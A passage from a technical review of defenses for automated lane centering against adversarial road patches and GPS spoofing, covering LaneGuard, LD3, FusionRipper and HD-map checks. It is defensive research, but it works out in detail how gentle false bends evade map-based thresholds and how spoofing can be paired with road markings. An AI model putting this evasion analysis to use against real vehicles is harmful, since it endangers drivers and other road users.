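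*WASABI* (2026) tracks lanes and the connections between them but does not address attacks. It accepts a new lane only after detecting it three times in a row and decides some properties by majority vote over ten frames. The complete system reduced how often connections appeared and disappeared by 63%. Most of this reduction came from other parts of the system, since turning off the tracking raised the rate only from 0.00134 to 0.00142. At 20 frames a second, waiting for three detections would delay an attacker by about a tenth of a second.

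Researchers have tested consistency checks much more thoroughly for object tracking than for lane perception. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a check that predicts where objects should be from their earlier motion and compares this with what the laser scanner detects. The check identified fake cars with a success rate of 98% and a recall of 91%, at 41 frames a second. This is a favorable case for the check, because a fake car that appears suddenly has no plausible history.

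*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* compares the detector's output with its output on a clean frame from half a second earlier. The average squared difference was 46.9 when a patch had appeared and 25.5 when none had, with standard deviations of 4.7 and 6.2. If the differences in both cases are normally distributed, a threshold of 37 would miss about 2% of patches and flag about 3% of harmless comparisons. At 20 comparisons a second, this would still cause more than one false alarm every two seconds. These patches also made whole objects vanish, which is a much larger change than a slight bend in a lane.

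Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense, are harder to detect. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues present PercepGuard, a recurrent network that uses only how an object's bounding box moves and changes shape. It raises an alarm if this movement does not fit the object detector's label, for instance when a "person" moves like a car. With a false positive rate of at most 5%, PercepGuard detected 99% of non-adaptive attacks and 85.6% of adaptive ones. Adding the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object raised detection of adaptive attacks to 99% in simulation. In trials with real patches shown on a screen or by a projector, it detected 43 of 45 attacks.

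Later attacks evaded PercepGuard far more often. *FlyTrap* (2025), an attack on cameras that follow a moving target, includes a version designed to keep its false boxes consistent over time. PercepGuard detected only 2.8% of these attacks, less than its roughly 5% false positive rate. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the attacker shifted the boxes only slightly and left the labels unchanged, and PercepGuard raised an alarm in 4 of 400 scenes. The second result is probably more relevant to lanes, because bending a lane gently is also a slight shift that leaves everything plausible.

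Checks on the raw video have a similar weakness. Man and colleagues point out that a patch can move consistently through the image, which defeats detectors that look for irregular motion between frames. A patch lying on the road does this because it moves exactly as the road does.

Geometry and tracking checks should therefore reject lanes that are too narrow, lines that cross or diverge sharply, bends no road would have, and false lanes that appear suddenly or flicker. These include lanes produced by careless use of stickers, paint or sunlight. A smooth bend within the legal limits passes, whether it comes from a patch or from well-placed paint, and a deliberate slow drift passes even more easily. PercepGuard improved by using a measurement that the attacker did not control, and a lane check needs one too. The car's yaw rate is unsuitable because the car turns to follow the false lane.

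### False alarms at exits, merges and roadworks

Real roads also violate these limits, most often at exits and merges. Where an exit begins, the right-hand line may curve away while the left one continues, so the lane seems to widen until a new line appears. At a merge, two lanes narrow into one. If a car at 30 m/s passes an exit every 3 km and the width check fails at each, there will be a false alarm every 100 seconds.

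Software can handle a missing or diverging line by relying on the other one. *Advances in centerline estimation for autonomous lateral control* describes a method that assumes the lane's sides are parallel and places a missing line one lane width from the remaining one. This works for short periods. But if the remaining line is false, the software copies the error to the other side and produces a lane of the correct width. An attacker could cause this by making the true line undetectable and bending the other.

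Waiting before accepting changes also delays the detection of real lanes. *WASABI*'s F1 score for detecting lanes was 0.412 with tracking and 0.422 without, because the tracker withholds lanes that have just come into view. The loss is small on average, but it occurs mostly where the road layout changes and the car needs the new lane soon.

A single curvature limit for all roads would have to allow for tight ramps, which would make it useless at highway speed. Caltrans, for example, permits a radius of 188 feet (57 m) on a ramp designed for 30 mph, about a ninth of the minimum radius for a 70 mph freeway. Tying the limit to the car's speed is better, but existing bends don't always match the road's design speed. FHWA, the US highway agency, distinguishes this designated speed from an "inferred" design speed, which it calculates from a bend's actual radius and slope. Drivers may exceed both.

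Roadworks are probably the worst case for these limits. Temporary lines can cross old ones, narrow the lane, and shift it sideways over a short distance, so they can look much like an attack. A gate that rejects the new lines keeps the car following the old ones, possibly toward workers or a barrier. Relaxing the limits wherever the road looks unusual would let attackers loosen them by altering the road's appearance. With a map of exits, ramps and bends, the software could relax the limits only at those places, but roadworks are often too recent to be on the map.

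## Comparing detected lanes with ordinary road maps and GPS

A road map shows where the road bends, and an attacker can't change the map by painting on the asphalt. Developers have long used maps to help lane detection. *Map-Enhanced Ego-Lane Detection in the Missing Feature Scenarios* (2020) reviews software that uses the map to choose between a straight and a curved lane model, or to look up the width and curvature of the road ahead. Where lane markings are missing, its own method takes the road's shape from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain.

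An ordinary road map can serve as a check on the detected lanes. If the map shows a straight road and the camera detects a bend, one of them is wrong. This check costs little, since any car with a navigation system already has a map and GNSS (satellite positioning, of which GPS is one system). However, GNSS errors in ordinary cars are often larger than the sideways movement an attacker needs to cause.

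### How accurately an ordinary car knows its position

In 2018, engineers at Ford drove 27,500 km, mostly on US and Canadian highways, with a satellite navigation receiver like those in production cars and a much better one as a reference. *Standalone and RTK GNSS on 30,000 km of North American Highways* (Reid, Pervez and colleagues, 2019) reports that the ordinary receiver's sideways error stayed within 1.92 m 68% of the time and within 3.88 m 95% of the time. It could identify which road the car was on 98% of the time, but which lane only 57% of the time. Real performance is probably worse, because the analysis removed constant errors and compared the receivers mainly where reception was good. The US government's page *GPS Accuracy* gives a similar figure for phones, with a typical error of up to 4.9 m under open sky and more near buildings, bridges and trees.

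A GPS receiver with a typical error of 2 m can't show that a car has moved 0.735 m toward the lane line. It may also update too slowly. Ford's ordinary receiver supplied one position per second, and the average dirty road patch attack takes 0.9 seconds, so an attack could start and succeed between two readings.

However, much of the GPS error stays nearly the same from one moment to the next. If every position is 2 m too far to the left, the car's track still has the right shape. A defense can therefore compare the shape of the detected lane with the shape of the road on the map without knowing exactly where the car is.

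### LaneGuard

Several of the researchers behind the dirty road patch attack built such a defense, LaneGuard. Sato, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks*, describe it as the first to use a public map and low-quality positioning against attacks of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Get the driver's route from a map service as a series of points. Smooth the points with a Gaussian filter, which averages each with its neighbors, and draw a smooth curve through them.
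2. Find the car on the route and estimate its heading from how its position has changed since the previous frame.
3. Rotate the route into the car's frame, so that the x-axis points straight ahead.
4. Shift the route sideways until it passes through the car. This is necessary because the map's line usually follows the middle of the road and not the middle of a lane.
5. Calculate the area between the shifted route and the detected lane center, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

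The gap area is

δ = ∫₀^D |R(x) − C(x)| dx

where R(x) is the sideways position of the shifted route at distance x ahead, C(x) is that of the detected lane center, and D is 20 m. The limit on distance is there because lane detection is less accurate further away. Dividing δ by 20 m gives the average gap in meters.

LaneGuard assumes that the car is in its lane and still points along the road when the attack begins. The route and the detected lane then start in the same direction from the car, so a large gap between them means that they bend differently.

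### Detection rates on recorded drives

Sato, Wang and colleagues tested LaneGuard on the 80 scenarios from the original dirty road patch experiments, using the lane detection network from OpenPilot 0.7.0. Each simulation started one second before the point for which they had generated the attack and lasted two seconds. They tried two public maps, with and without smoothing. For comparison, they replaced the map with the human driver's recorded track and with a track simulated from the lanes detected without an attack.

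| Source of the road's shape | Attacks detected | Alarm threshold | Average gap area under attack | Average gap area without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStreetMap, smoothed | 89% | 89.8 m² | 141.1 m² | 28.6 m² |
| Google Maps, smoothed | 89% | 92.3 m² | 143.1 m² | 33.1 m² |
| OpenStreetMap, not smoothed | 91% | 106.8 m² | 161.6 m² | 30.6 m² |
| Google Maps, not smoothed | 65% | 109.4 m² | 198.0 m² | 66.2 m² |
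| Human driver's track | 85% | 74.2 m² | 141.0 m² | 28.8 m² |
| Simulated track | 76% | 125.7 m² | 142.9 m² | 43.3 m² |

Smoothing matters a great deal for Google Maps, whose points are close together and zigzag. OpenStreetMap's points are further apart, and smoothing them may remove a little real information.

The 89% is somewhat optimistic because Sato, Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize the detection rate on the same attacks. They must also have given some weight to false alarms, since a threshold of zero would detect every attack, but they don't explain how.

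The false positive test covered the first second of each of 11,558 harmless five-second drives. With OpenStreetMap and the same threshold, LaneGuard raised a false alarm on 12% of frames. At that rate, it would be in alarm for about seven minutes of every hour. The drives were also fairly easy, because the selection excluded speeds below 45 km/h and any drive in which the human driver's track differed by a meter or more from the track that lane centering would have followed. This removed most lane changes and turns, when a car does not point along its lane.

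All the drives came from comma2k19 (Schäfer, Santana and colleagues, 2018, *A Commute in Data*), a dataset of commutes recorded with a dashcam and an inexpensive receiver along a 20 km section of California's Highway 280. The rate could be quite different on other roads, particularly in cities, where buildings block and reflect satellite signals.

### The highway run

Sato, Wang and colleagues also ran LaneGuard live in a car on 2 km of highway at about 120 km/h. To simulate an attack, they added the average lane shift from the earlier attacks to the lane center that OpenPilot detected. LaneGuard raised no false alarms and missed the simulated attack four times, each for a single frame (0.05 seconds), so an alarm would have come within a tenth of a second.

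This is a much weaker test than the one on recorded drives. At 120 km/h, 2 km takes one minute, and a minute without false alarms on one stretch of road does not rule out a high rate elsewhere. The simulated attack was also the average one, with a gap area far above the threshold, and attacks that bend the lane less are harder to detect. Sato, Wang and colleagues consider a delay of 0.1 seconds negligible compared with human reaction time, but people already react too slowly to counter the average dirty road patch.

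### Where the false alarms come from

Sato, Wang and colleagues found two common causes of the false alarms. The first was matching the car to the wrong point on the route. In their example, the route already curved left while the real road stayed straight for about another 100 m. The second was that the car did not point exactly along the road. In that example, the detected lane looked accurate but the route pointed in the wrong direction.

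A rough breakdown of the gap area, which is not in the LaneGuard paper, helps to compare these causes. If the car is a distance o from the lane center, the heading is wrong by an angle θ (in radians), and the curvatures of lane and route differ by κ, then

δ ≈ oD + θD²/2 + κD³/6

provided that all three errors push the same way. With D = 20 m, a car 20 cm off center adds 4 m² and a heading error of 1° adds 3.5 m². Failing to match a bend with a 500 m radius adds only 2.7 m², so on a highway, placing a bend at the wrong point on the route can't cause a false alarm by itself.

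Heading error is probably a larger problem than position error. On its own, it would have to be about 8° to produce the harmless average of 29 m². Position error can't be the main cause, because LaneGuard shifts the route to pass through the car, which removes any constant sideways error. Sato, Wang and colleagues nevertheless consider the harmless average reasonable because phone-grade GNSS is accurate only to 4.9 m. The map doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because replacing it with the human driver's track left the harmless average almost unchanged.

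Sato, Wang and colleagues tried the mean, median, minimum and maximum of the gap area over windows of different lengths, but none improved on a single frame. Taking the minimum slightly reduced false alarms but missed many more attacks. They suspect that the smoothed route and the heading assumption make the gap area nearly the same in neighboring frames. When the software matches a car to the wrong part of the map, the error also lasts for many frames.

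A better heading estimate looks more promising. Wheel sensors and gyroscopes measure motion accurately and many times a second, but they drift over time. Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* that absolute positions, such as those from satellites, can correct this drift. Schäfer and colleagues estimated heading to within about 0.25° by processing raw satellite measurements, motion-sensor data and video together after the drives. An error of that size adds less than 1 m² to the gap area. It is unclear whether a car could match this accuracy live, and it would have to do so without relying on road markings that an attacker may have altered.

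### Gentle bends that stay below the threshold

LaneGuard's threshold of 90 m² allows very large errors. A straight false lane would have to point 24° away from the road to reach it, which puts the lane 9 m to the side at a distance of 20 m. A parabolic false lane would have to be 13.5 m to the side at that distance. A false lane that leads 5 m sideways within 20 m, enough to take the car into oncoming traffic, has a gap area of only 33 to 50 m².

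The simulated attacks exceeded the threshold because they bent the detected lane so sharply. If the average false lane was a parabola, it was 21 m to the side at 20 m ahead, and no car could follow it at speed. Sato and colleagues optimized the patches to bend the lane as far as possible. But OpenPilot limits how quickly the steering can turn, to 0.25° every hundredth of a second in their tests, so much of that bend did not turn the car any further. An adaptive attacker could therefore bend the lane less and still steer the car nearly as far off course.

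Sato, Wang and colleagues recognize that an attacker might lead the car out of its lane gradually while keeping the gap area below the threshold. They argue that this should take longer, giving the driver time to take over, and leave the question to future work. A calculation of what such an attack needs, again not theirs, suggests that their argument is wrong.

Suppose that the road is straight and the false lane is a gentle bend, approximately the parabola y = κx²/2. The gap area is then

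δ = ∫₀^D κx²/2 dx = κD³/6

At 30 m/s, a bend that requires a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² has a curvature of 3/30², or 0.0033 per meter, and a radius of 300 m. Over 20 m, its gap area is 4.4 m², a twentieth of the threshold and less than a sixth of the average for harmless cases. If the car follows the bend exactly, it moves 0.735 m sideways and reaches the line of a highway lane in 0.7 seconds, sooner than it would with the average dirty road patch.

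A real car would not follow the bend exactly, because the steering takes time to turn. With a wheelbase of 2.7 m and a steering ratio of 15 to 1, and ignoring tire slip, the steering wheel has to turn about 8°. At OpenPilot's steering rate limit, this takes 0.3 seconds, so the car reaches the lane line later, at about 0.85 seconds. The driver would still have far less than 2.5 seconds to react.

The gap area may grow during the attack because the car turns away from the road. If LaneGuard's heading estimate detects this turn, the route points to one side in the car's frame. The table adds this effect to the calculation, again for a car that follows the bend exactly.

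| False bend on a straight road, at 30 m/s | Time to reach the lane line | Gap area at the start | Gap area at the lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m radius (3 m/s²) | 0.7 s | 4.4 m² | 18 m² |
| 497 m radius (sharpest permitted at 70 mph in California) | 0.9 s | 2.7 m² | 14 m² |
| 3,800 m radius (gentlest dangerous bend) | 2.5 s | 0.4 m² | 4 m² |

All of these are below the harmless average, so no threshold would separate such attacks from normal driving. No one has proven that an attacker can make a patch that produces a moderate bend this precisely, frame after frame.

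Looking further ahead would help, because the gap area from a false bend grows with the cube of the distance, while the area from a heading error grows only with the square. Over 60 m, a false bend with a 500 m radius produces a gap area of 72 m², compared with 31 m² for a heading error of 1°. But the lane estimate is less reliable at that distance, and map errors matter more. If the map has a point every 50 m along a road and one point is a meter out of place, a curve through the points bends with a radius of about 1,250 m, three times as sharp as the gentlest dangerous bend.

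### Navigation maps as an input instead of a check

Later research has mostly combined navigation maps with lane perception, which makes the map less useful as an independent check. *Effective and Low-cost Lane-based Map Localization for Vehicle-Centric Route Generation* (2026) shifts the navigation route to fit the detected lanes. In a test with simulated GPS errors of up to 10 m, sensor corrections and this alignment together reduced the route's error from 5.8 m to about 1 m. This is useful for guiding a car, but a false lane would shift the route too, so the two would agree when compared afterwards. *Online Navigation Refinement* (2025) matches each road on the map to the lanes the car perceives to give lane-by-lane directions.

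Other methods feed the map into the network that detects the lanes. *Enhancing Online Road Network Perception and Reasoning with Standard Definition Maps* (2024) did this with OpenStreetMap and found that shifting the map by up to 1 m and rotating it by up to 5° lowered performance by at most 5%. This tolerance is necessary with ordinary GNSS but is a disadvantage against an attack. Over 20 m, a false bend with a 500 m radius turns by 2.3° and moves 0.4 m sideways, so the network could easily treat the disagreement with the map as an ordinary map error. *NavMapFusion* (2025) found that training with more location noise helped its network cope with inaccurate positions, but by making it rely less on the map.

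A navigation map may be more reliable for a road's layout than for its exact shape. *An Open-Source Tool for Reproducible Freeway Network Extraction from OpenStreetMap* (2026) compared freeways in OpenStreetMap with aerial images. It found 20 errors in the number of lanes, but only three corrections added or deleted a ramp. The points where ramps join or leave the freeway were often slightly out of place, so software that relaxes its lane-width checks at mapped exits would need a margin around each exit's position.

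The map also has to be trustworthy. *WIP: Evaluation of Threats and Impacts of HD Map Tampering Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can edit OpenStreetMap. An attacker would have little need to edit the map to hide a gentle bend from LaneGuard, but could change a road's shape to set off false alarms in every car that uses the map. A carmaker could reduce this risk by distributing a reviewed and digitally signed copy, although that copy would be slower to include real changes to the road. Neither reviewing nor signing the map protects the car's GPS position, which an attacker can falsify by transmitting fake satellite signals.

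## Comparing detected lanes with lane-level maps and precise localization

LaneGuard can compare only the shape of the road, because an ordinary satellite receiver is too inaccurate to show where the car is in its lane. A lane-level map, often called an HD map, stores the surveyed position of every lane line. A car that can locate itself on such a map to within a few centimeters can calculate its lateral offset without using the paint on the road.

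### Finding the car's place in its lane

Lane-level maps store each lane as a series of points with coordinates, together with the lane's type and an identifying number. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, calculate the car's distance from a lane line in three steps. Their software finds the stretch of line nearest to the car's estimated position, joins the stored points with a straight segment, and measures the distance to it. If the segment lies on y = kx + m and the car is at (x₀, y₀), the distance is

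|kx₀ − y₀ + m| / √(k² + 1)

Straight segments between points cut across bends, so the points have to be close together. On a bend with a 500 m radius, a segment is up to 10 cm from the real line if the points are 20 m apart, and up to 2.5 cm away if they are 10 m apart.

The car also has to know its own position this accurately. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won et al., 2020) explains how driverless vehicles do this. GPS with corrections from ground stations can be accurate to centimeters, but buildings and the atmosphere disturb it. A lidar (laser scanner) measures the surroundings, and software matches the scan to scans stored with the map. Accelerometers and gyroscopes track the car's motion between these measurements. In Baidu's Apollo, a Kalman filter predicts the position from the motion sensors 200 times a second, then corrects it with lidar five times a second and with GPS once a second.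 In tests by Apollo's developers, the combined position was accurate to 5.4 cm.

A false road marking should hardly disturb a position found by matching lidar scans to a map. The extended version of *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* tested this by erasing the lane lines from recorded lidar scans or moving them by half a lane. Apollo's lidar matching was accurate to between 6.3 and 6.5 cm with the original, erased and moved lines, probably because buildings and roadside objects are more distinctive. If a car instead locates itself by matching the lane lines in its camera image to the map, a false lane also shifts the estimated position, so the position is no longer independent of the detected lanes.

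The same paper describes LD3, a defense that compares the lateral offset from the map with the one from the camera. It calculates the camera's offset from one detected line:

D = w/2 − d_left  or  D = d_right − w/2

where w is the lane's width from the map, d_left and d_right are the distances to the lines, and a positive D means that the car is left of center. LD3 uses whichever line is nearer. Where a lane splits, the wrongly detected line is usually the one further away, so this avoids many false alarms. It could help an attacker, however, because a false line painted inside the lane is nearer than the real one.

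### Maps in production hands-free systems

General Motors uses lane-level maps in Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while they watch the road. According to General Motors' *On the job* (2025), the map supplies the road's curvature and the proper steering angle before the car reaches a bend. The sensors then check the car's position and surroundings, and the system permits hands-free driving if their readings match the map. Chevrolet says hands-free driving also requires GPS reception and lane markings that the cameras can detect. The camera still matters for steering. According to OnStar's *How to report Super Cruise map errors?*, it detects the marked lanes that help the car stay in position.

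St. John and Householder (2026) report in *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* that Ford's BlueCruise also works only on selected roads, which total over 130,000 miles. They add that no passenger car now in production lets the driver look away from the road. General Motors plans to sell one that does in 2028.

If the map is wrong or missing, Super Cruise tends to switch itself off. Around October 1, 2020, an error in a new version of the map began making it disengage shortly after drivers engaged it in Arizona, Iowa and Texas. General Motors' *Super Cruise Disengages Shortly After Engagement* (2020) announced a corrected map for October 23. General Motors' *Super Cruise Unavailable With “No Road Information” Message* (2026) describes cars in which the system does not engage on approved roads.

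Switching off is a sensible response to map errors, but it gives little protection against a road patch, because the driver usually can't take over in time. To prevent a lane departure, the car would have to stop following the false lane as soon as it detects the mismatch. *On the job* gives no figure for how large a mismatch Super Cruise tolerates.

These maps are expensive to make. A supplier surveys each road with lidar, and General Motors converts the data, calculates curvatures and removes roads that don't meet its requirements, such as those with traffic signals too close together. Cars then receive the map over the air. General Motors had 90 people working on this in 2025, not counting its suppliers' staff. Super Cruise covered over 600,000 miles of road in the US and Canada at the time, and St. John and Householder put it at over 630,000 for October 2026. The US alone has about four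 million miles of public road, so a defense that needs such a map leaves most roads unprotected.

Roadworks are difficult because the camera correctly detects temporary lines while the map still stores the old ones. General Motors worked with the US Department of Transportation on a common format for reporting work zones, which more than half of the states had adopted by 2025. Such reports could indicate where to expect a mismatch, but a car that ignores the map in a work zone also loses the map's protection there. Changes to the surroundings can also make the car's position estimate less accurate, because lidar matching gets worse when the stored scans are out of date.

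### GPS spoofing and FusionRipper

LD3 is designed to protect the position estimate by checking it against the camera. An attacker can corrupt the estimate with fake satellite signals (GPS spoofing). Combining GPS with lidar and motion sensors normally limits the damage. Shen and colleagues searched for the most harmful ten-second spoofing sequence at each point of a recorded drive, and 71% of these sequences moved Apollo's position estimate by less than 50 cm.

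In 14% of cases, however, the error grew exponentially to more than 2 m. This happened mostly when the filter's estimate and the lidar matching were both uncertain, so the filter gave GPS more weight. Eventually the estimate moved so far that the filter rejected the correct lidar positions as outliers and followed the false GPS signal.

In FusionRipper, the attack that Shen and colleagues developed from this, the attacker waits for such a moment. The attacker follows the car and adds a small constant error until the car starts to drift, then increases the error rapidly. The car steers to bring its estimated position back to the lane center, so it moves in the opposite direction to the error. With two minutes and the best settings for each of six recordings, the attack would have taken the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into oncoming traffic in at least 91.3%. It needed less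 than 35 seconds on average.

### How LD3 detects a wrong position

LD3 runs the comparison each time the lane detection network produces an output, typically 20 times a second. The residual r is the map's offset minus the camera's. A CUSUM detector then calculates

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + |r_i| − b),  S₀ = 0

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. The constant b is subtracted at every step so that ordinary disagreement does not add up to an alarm.

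In driving without attacks, the map and camera always agreed to within 0.6 m, so LD3 sets b to 0.6 m and τ to 0.1 m. A gap of 0.75 m then raises an alarm immediately, and a gap of 0.65 m raises one on the third check, but a gap of 0.59 m never does, however long it lasts. CUSUM therefore works almost like a simple limit of 0.6 to 0.7 m on the gap.

*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* reports a test on 562 FusionRipper attack traces, 344 on local roads and 218 on highways, some of them with snow on the road. LD3 detected all of them, with no false positives in the corresponding harmless driving. This is the strongest detection result for any comparison between a camera and a map, but three features of the test make it look better than it would on the road:

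- The 562 traces came from only four recorded drives, with attacks starting at successive moments, so they are far from independent.
- LD3's designers chose b and τ to give the best results on the same traces.
- The recordings contained no attack, so the researchers had to simulate the car's movement. They shifted the camera's offset in the opposite direction to the position error, but apparently left the error in the map's offset too. The residual then counts the same error twice.

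The third point affects how early the alarm comes. In one example, LD3 detected the attack at a deviation of 0.36 m, about half of the 0.7 m that should be needed. A real car steers its estimated position back to the center, so the map's offset stays near zero and the residual only about equals the car's actual movement. The alarm would then come at 0.6 to 0.7 m, when the car is almost at the lane line. FusionRipper counted as successful only at deviations of 1.3 m on local roads and 1.9 m on highways, so LD3 should still detect it before then, but at a larger deviation than the test average of under 0.5 m.

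A separate night drive of about 25 km gave the same perfect result on 98 segments with an added position error and 98 without. Even with no false alarms in 98 segments, the actual false positive rate could be around 3% per segment, or one false alarm every 8 km.

SAVIOR, the motion-model check, did only slightly better than random guessing on the four drives. It predicts the car's position from its steering and acceleration commands and uses CUSUM to compare the prediction with GPS. On a local road with many bends, its motion model was wrong by an average of 1.08 m after one second, which is more than enough to hide a lane departure. The recordings did not include steering commands, so the researchers reconstructed them with Apollo. SAVIOR did no better on a dataset with the original commands, which suggests that the reconstruction did not cause the poor results.

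CUSUM also did less well in other tests. Chen and colleagues compared the camera's offset with one calculated from the map and GPS, in simulators and on recorded drives. When the GPS error grew gradually, CUSUM detected 85% of the attacked data, and 73% of its alarms were correct. A recurrent network trained on the differences between the two offsets in attack-free data detected 90%, and 98% of its alarms were correct. LD3 checks the combined position because GPS alone is much noisier, which may explain much of the difference between the two CUSUM results.

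### Stopping without trusting either source

After an alarm, LD3 brakes at 4 m/s² and tries to stop the car in its lane. From the average highway speed at detection, 27.3 m/s, stopping takes about 7 seconds and 93 m. The car still has to steer while braking, even though one of its two sources is wrong and the residual does not show which.

LD3 combines the sources with a Kalman filter but changes their uncertainties, because an attacker may control the ones that the sources report. The uncertainty of the map-based offset becomes

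R_map = λ √(ΣD_map / ΣD_cam) + (1 − λ) P_map

where ΣD_map and ΣD_cam are the sums of the absolute offsets over a recent period, P_map is the reported uncertainty and λ sets the balance. The formula for the camera swaps the two sources. A source that has shown the car further from the lane center therefore gets less weight. If one source's offsets add up to four times the other's and λ is 1, its uncertainty is four times as large, and its weight relative to the other falls to roughly a quarter.

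On the recorded drives, no attack reached its goal once LD3 responded. The car crossed the lane line temporarily in 4 of the 562 traces and always stopped inside its lane. When the car only braked, over 75% of the attacks in one set of 182 highway traces still succeeded, even though LD3 had detected every one, because the car kept steering by the false position while it slowed down.

In closed-loop simulations of four scenarios with ten runs each, the car's largest deviation with LD3 averaged 0.43 to 0.69 m, and the car always stopped in its lane. With braking alone, the average was 0.90 to 1.69 m, and the car stopped across the lane line or hit a curb or divider.

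The designers also tested LD3 on a driverless research vehicle in a parking lot, in a lane 3.5 m wide. Over three runs at each speed, the largest deviation averaged 0.27 m at 2 m/s and 0.36 m at 4 m/s, and the vehicle stopped within 0.1 m of the center. Without LD3, they had to press the emergency button to keep it from hitting the curb. Both speeds are far below normal traffic speeds, and the test didn't include real lane detection because the vehicle's software could only detect lane lines as pixels. The designers instead took the lane offset from the map and the vehicle's correct position.

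### When the road marking is false and the map is right

The same residual can reveal a false lane, but it does so late. Suppose a patch makes a straight lane appear to bend. At first, the car is in the center of both the real lane and the false one, so the camera's offset and the map's offset agree. If the car then follows the false bend perfectly, the camera's offset stays at zero while the map's offset grows, so the residual reaches 0.6 m only when the car has moved 0.6 m from the center of the real lane.

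The detected position of the lane ahead changes immediately. At a distance d, a false bend of radius R puts the detected lane center d²/(2R) to one side of its position on the map. The table compares the two kinds of gap for a car that follows the false bend exactly at 30 m/s on a straight road.

| Radius of the false bend | Gap 20 m ahead, at the start | Gap 40 m ahead, at the start | Time until the offset gap at the car is 0.6 m | Time until the car reaches the lane line |
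|---|---|---|---|---|
| 497 m | 0.40 m | 1.6 m | 0.81 s | 0.90 s |
| 1,524 m | 0.13 m | 0.52 m | 1.4 s | 1.6 s |
| 3,800 m | 0.05 m | 0.21 m | 2.3 s | 2.5 s |

With LD3's settings, the alarm for the sharpest bend would come at about 0.9 seconds, just as the car reaches the lane line. By then, the car would be moving sideways at 1.6 m/s. Even if it immediately steered back as sharply as it had steered out, it would move another 0.73 m before its sideways motion stopped.

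Lowering the threshold would help on wider roads but not on narrow ones. A deviation of 0.285 m takes a car to the line of a 2.7 m lane, and the camera's offset in LD3's recordings was wrong by 0.12 to 0.29 m on average without any attack. A threshold low enough to prevent lane departure on such a road would therefore cause many false alarms.

Comparing the lane ahead looks much more promising for sharp bends. A heading error of 0.25° shifts the map's lane by 17 cm at 40 m, which is small compared with 1.6 m but almost as large as the gap from the gentlest dangerous bend. The camera's own errors also increase with distance. Super Cruise already has the road's curvature from its map, so its agreement check may include the lane's shape. LD3 uses only the offset at the car, so its results provide no direct evidence for a comparison further ahead.

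Some attacks change the offset immediately. If a marking shifts both detected lines sideways by 0.8 m at the car, LD3 should detect the shift on the first check. A dirty road patch may also change the offset quickly, because it can bend the detected lane far more sharply than the car can follow.

### LD3's test against a road patch

The extended version of *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* also tests whether an attacker can exploit the camera during the vehicle's response to an alarm. A vehicle with LD3 normally steers by its map position and uses the camera only as a check, so a road patch can't affect its steering before an alarm. But the patch can trigger the alarm, and the camera then influences the steering while the vehicle stops.

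The researchers averaged the false lane offsets from 40 dirty road patch attacks and applied them to the recorded drives, starting at 0.7 m. The car's largest deviation averaged 0.08 m, and it stopped an average of 0.02 m from the center without ever touching a lane line. The camera received little weight because its offset was large, so the correct map position dominated. The attack still forced the car to stop in its lane, which can be dangerous on a highway.

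This result may not carry over to ordinary automated lane centering, where the car steers by the camera before the alarm. If the car accurately follows a gentle false bend, the camera's offset stays small while the map correctly shows the car leaving its lane. LD3's formula would then give less weight to the map and more to the false lane. It could also give more weight to a spoofed position that the car follows accurately, although LD3 avoided this in the simulations, perhaps because the position error grew faster than the car could steer. A lane-centering system would need a different rule, such as giving less weight to a source whose predicted path leaves the lane shown by the other source.

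The test also used an average attack not designed against LD3's formula. An attacker who kept the false offset small would give it more weight in the steering, but it would push the car less in each frame.

### Attacks on the map and the position

Using a map as the reference gives attackers another target, the car's estimated position. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, explain that slow spoofing remains hard to detect because each position may look plausible while its disagreement with the car's measured motion builds up. They therefore compare position with measured motion over time. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) notes that much recent research has moved toward such comparisons between sensors, which can be added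 to existing cars through software.

Some responses to GPS spoofing make the car more vulnerable to road markings. When the system by Chen and colleagues detects an attack, it discards GPS and estimates the position from motion sensors, the map and the camera's lane offset. On recorded drives with a spoofed signal, this reduced the position error from 2.9 to 0.3 m. But the lateral position then depends on the camera, so an attacker could use crude spoofing to make the software discard GPS, then falsify the lateral position with a road patch.

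False map data would affect every car that receives it. Lane-level maps are harder to alter than OpenStreetMap because the carmaker controls their distribution, but an attacker with access to the supplier or the update system could move lane lines over a large area. The faulty map in the Super Cruise error of 2020 reached cars in three states at once. The system switched off, as it should when the map and camera do not match, but a system that relied on the map without checking it against the camera would not have had this protection.

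Some newer systems build a lane-level map from the car's own sensors as it drives, which avoids the cost of surveying and the laborious manual annotation that traditional maps need. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* shows that a flashlight or patch at the roadside can cause errors in these maps. The attack exploits scenes where the two sides of the road differ. If another boundary remains clearly visible, the network may still recover the road's true shape from it.

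In *TwinIR*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) attack several points at once to remove this redundancy, using near-infrared light, which a camera can detect but people barely see. On the nuScenes collection of recorded drives, the attack lowered the map networks' accuracy score by only 3 to 9 points but raised the share of unsafe planned paths by 19 to 20 points. A live map built from the camera is therefore a poor check on lane detection, because one attack can corrupt both, but a surveyed map doesn't have this weakness.

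### Attacking both sources at once

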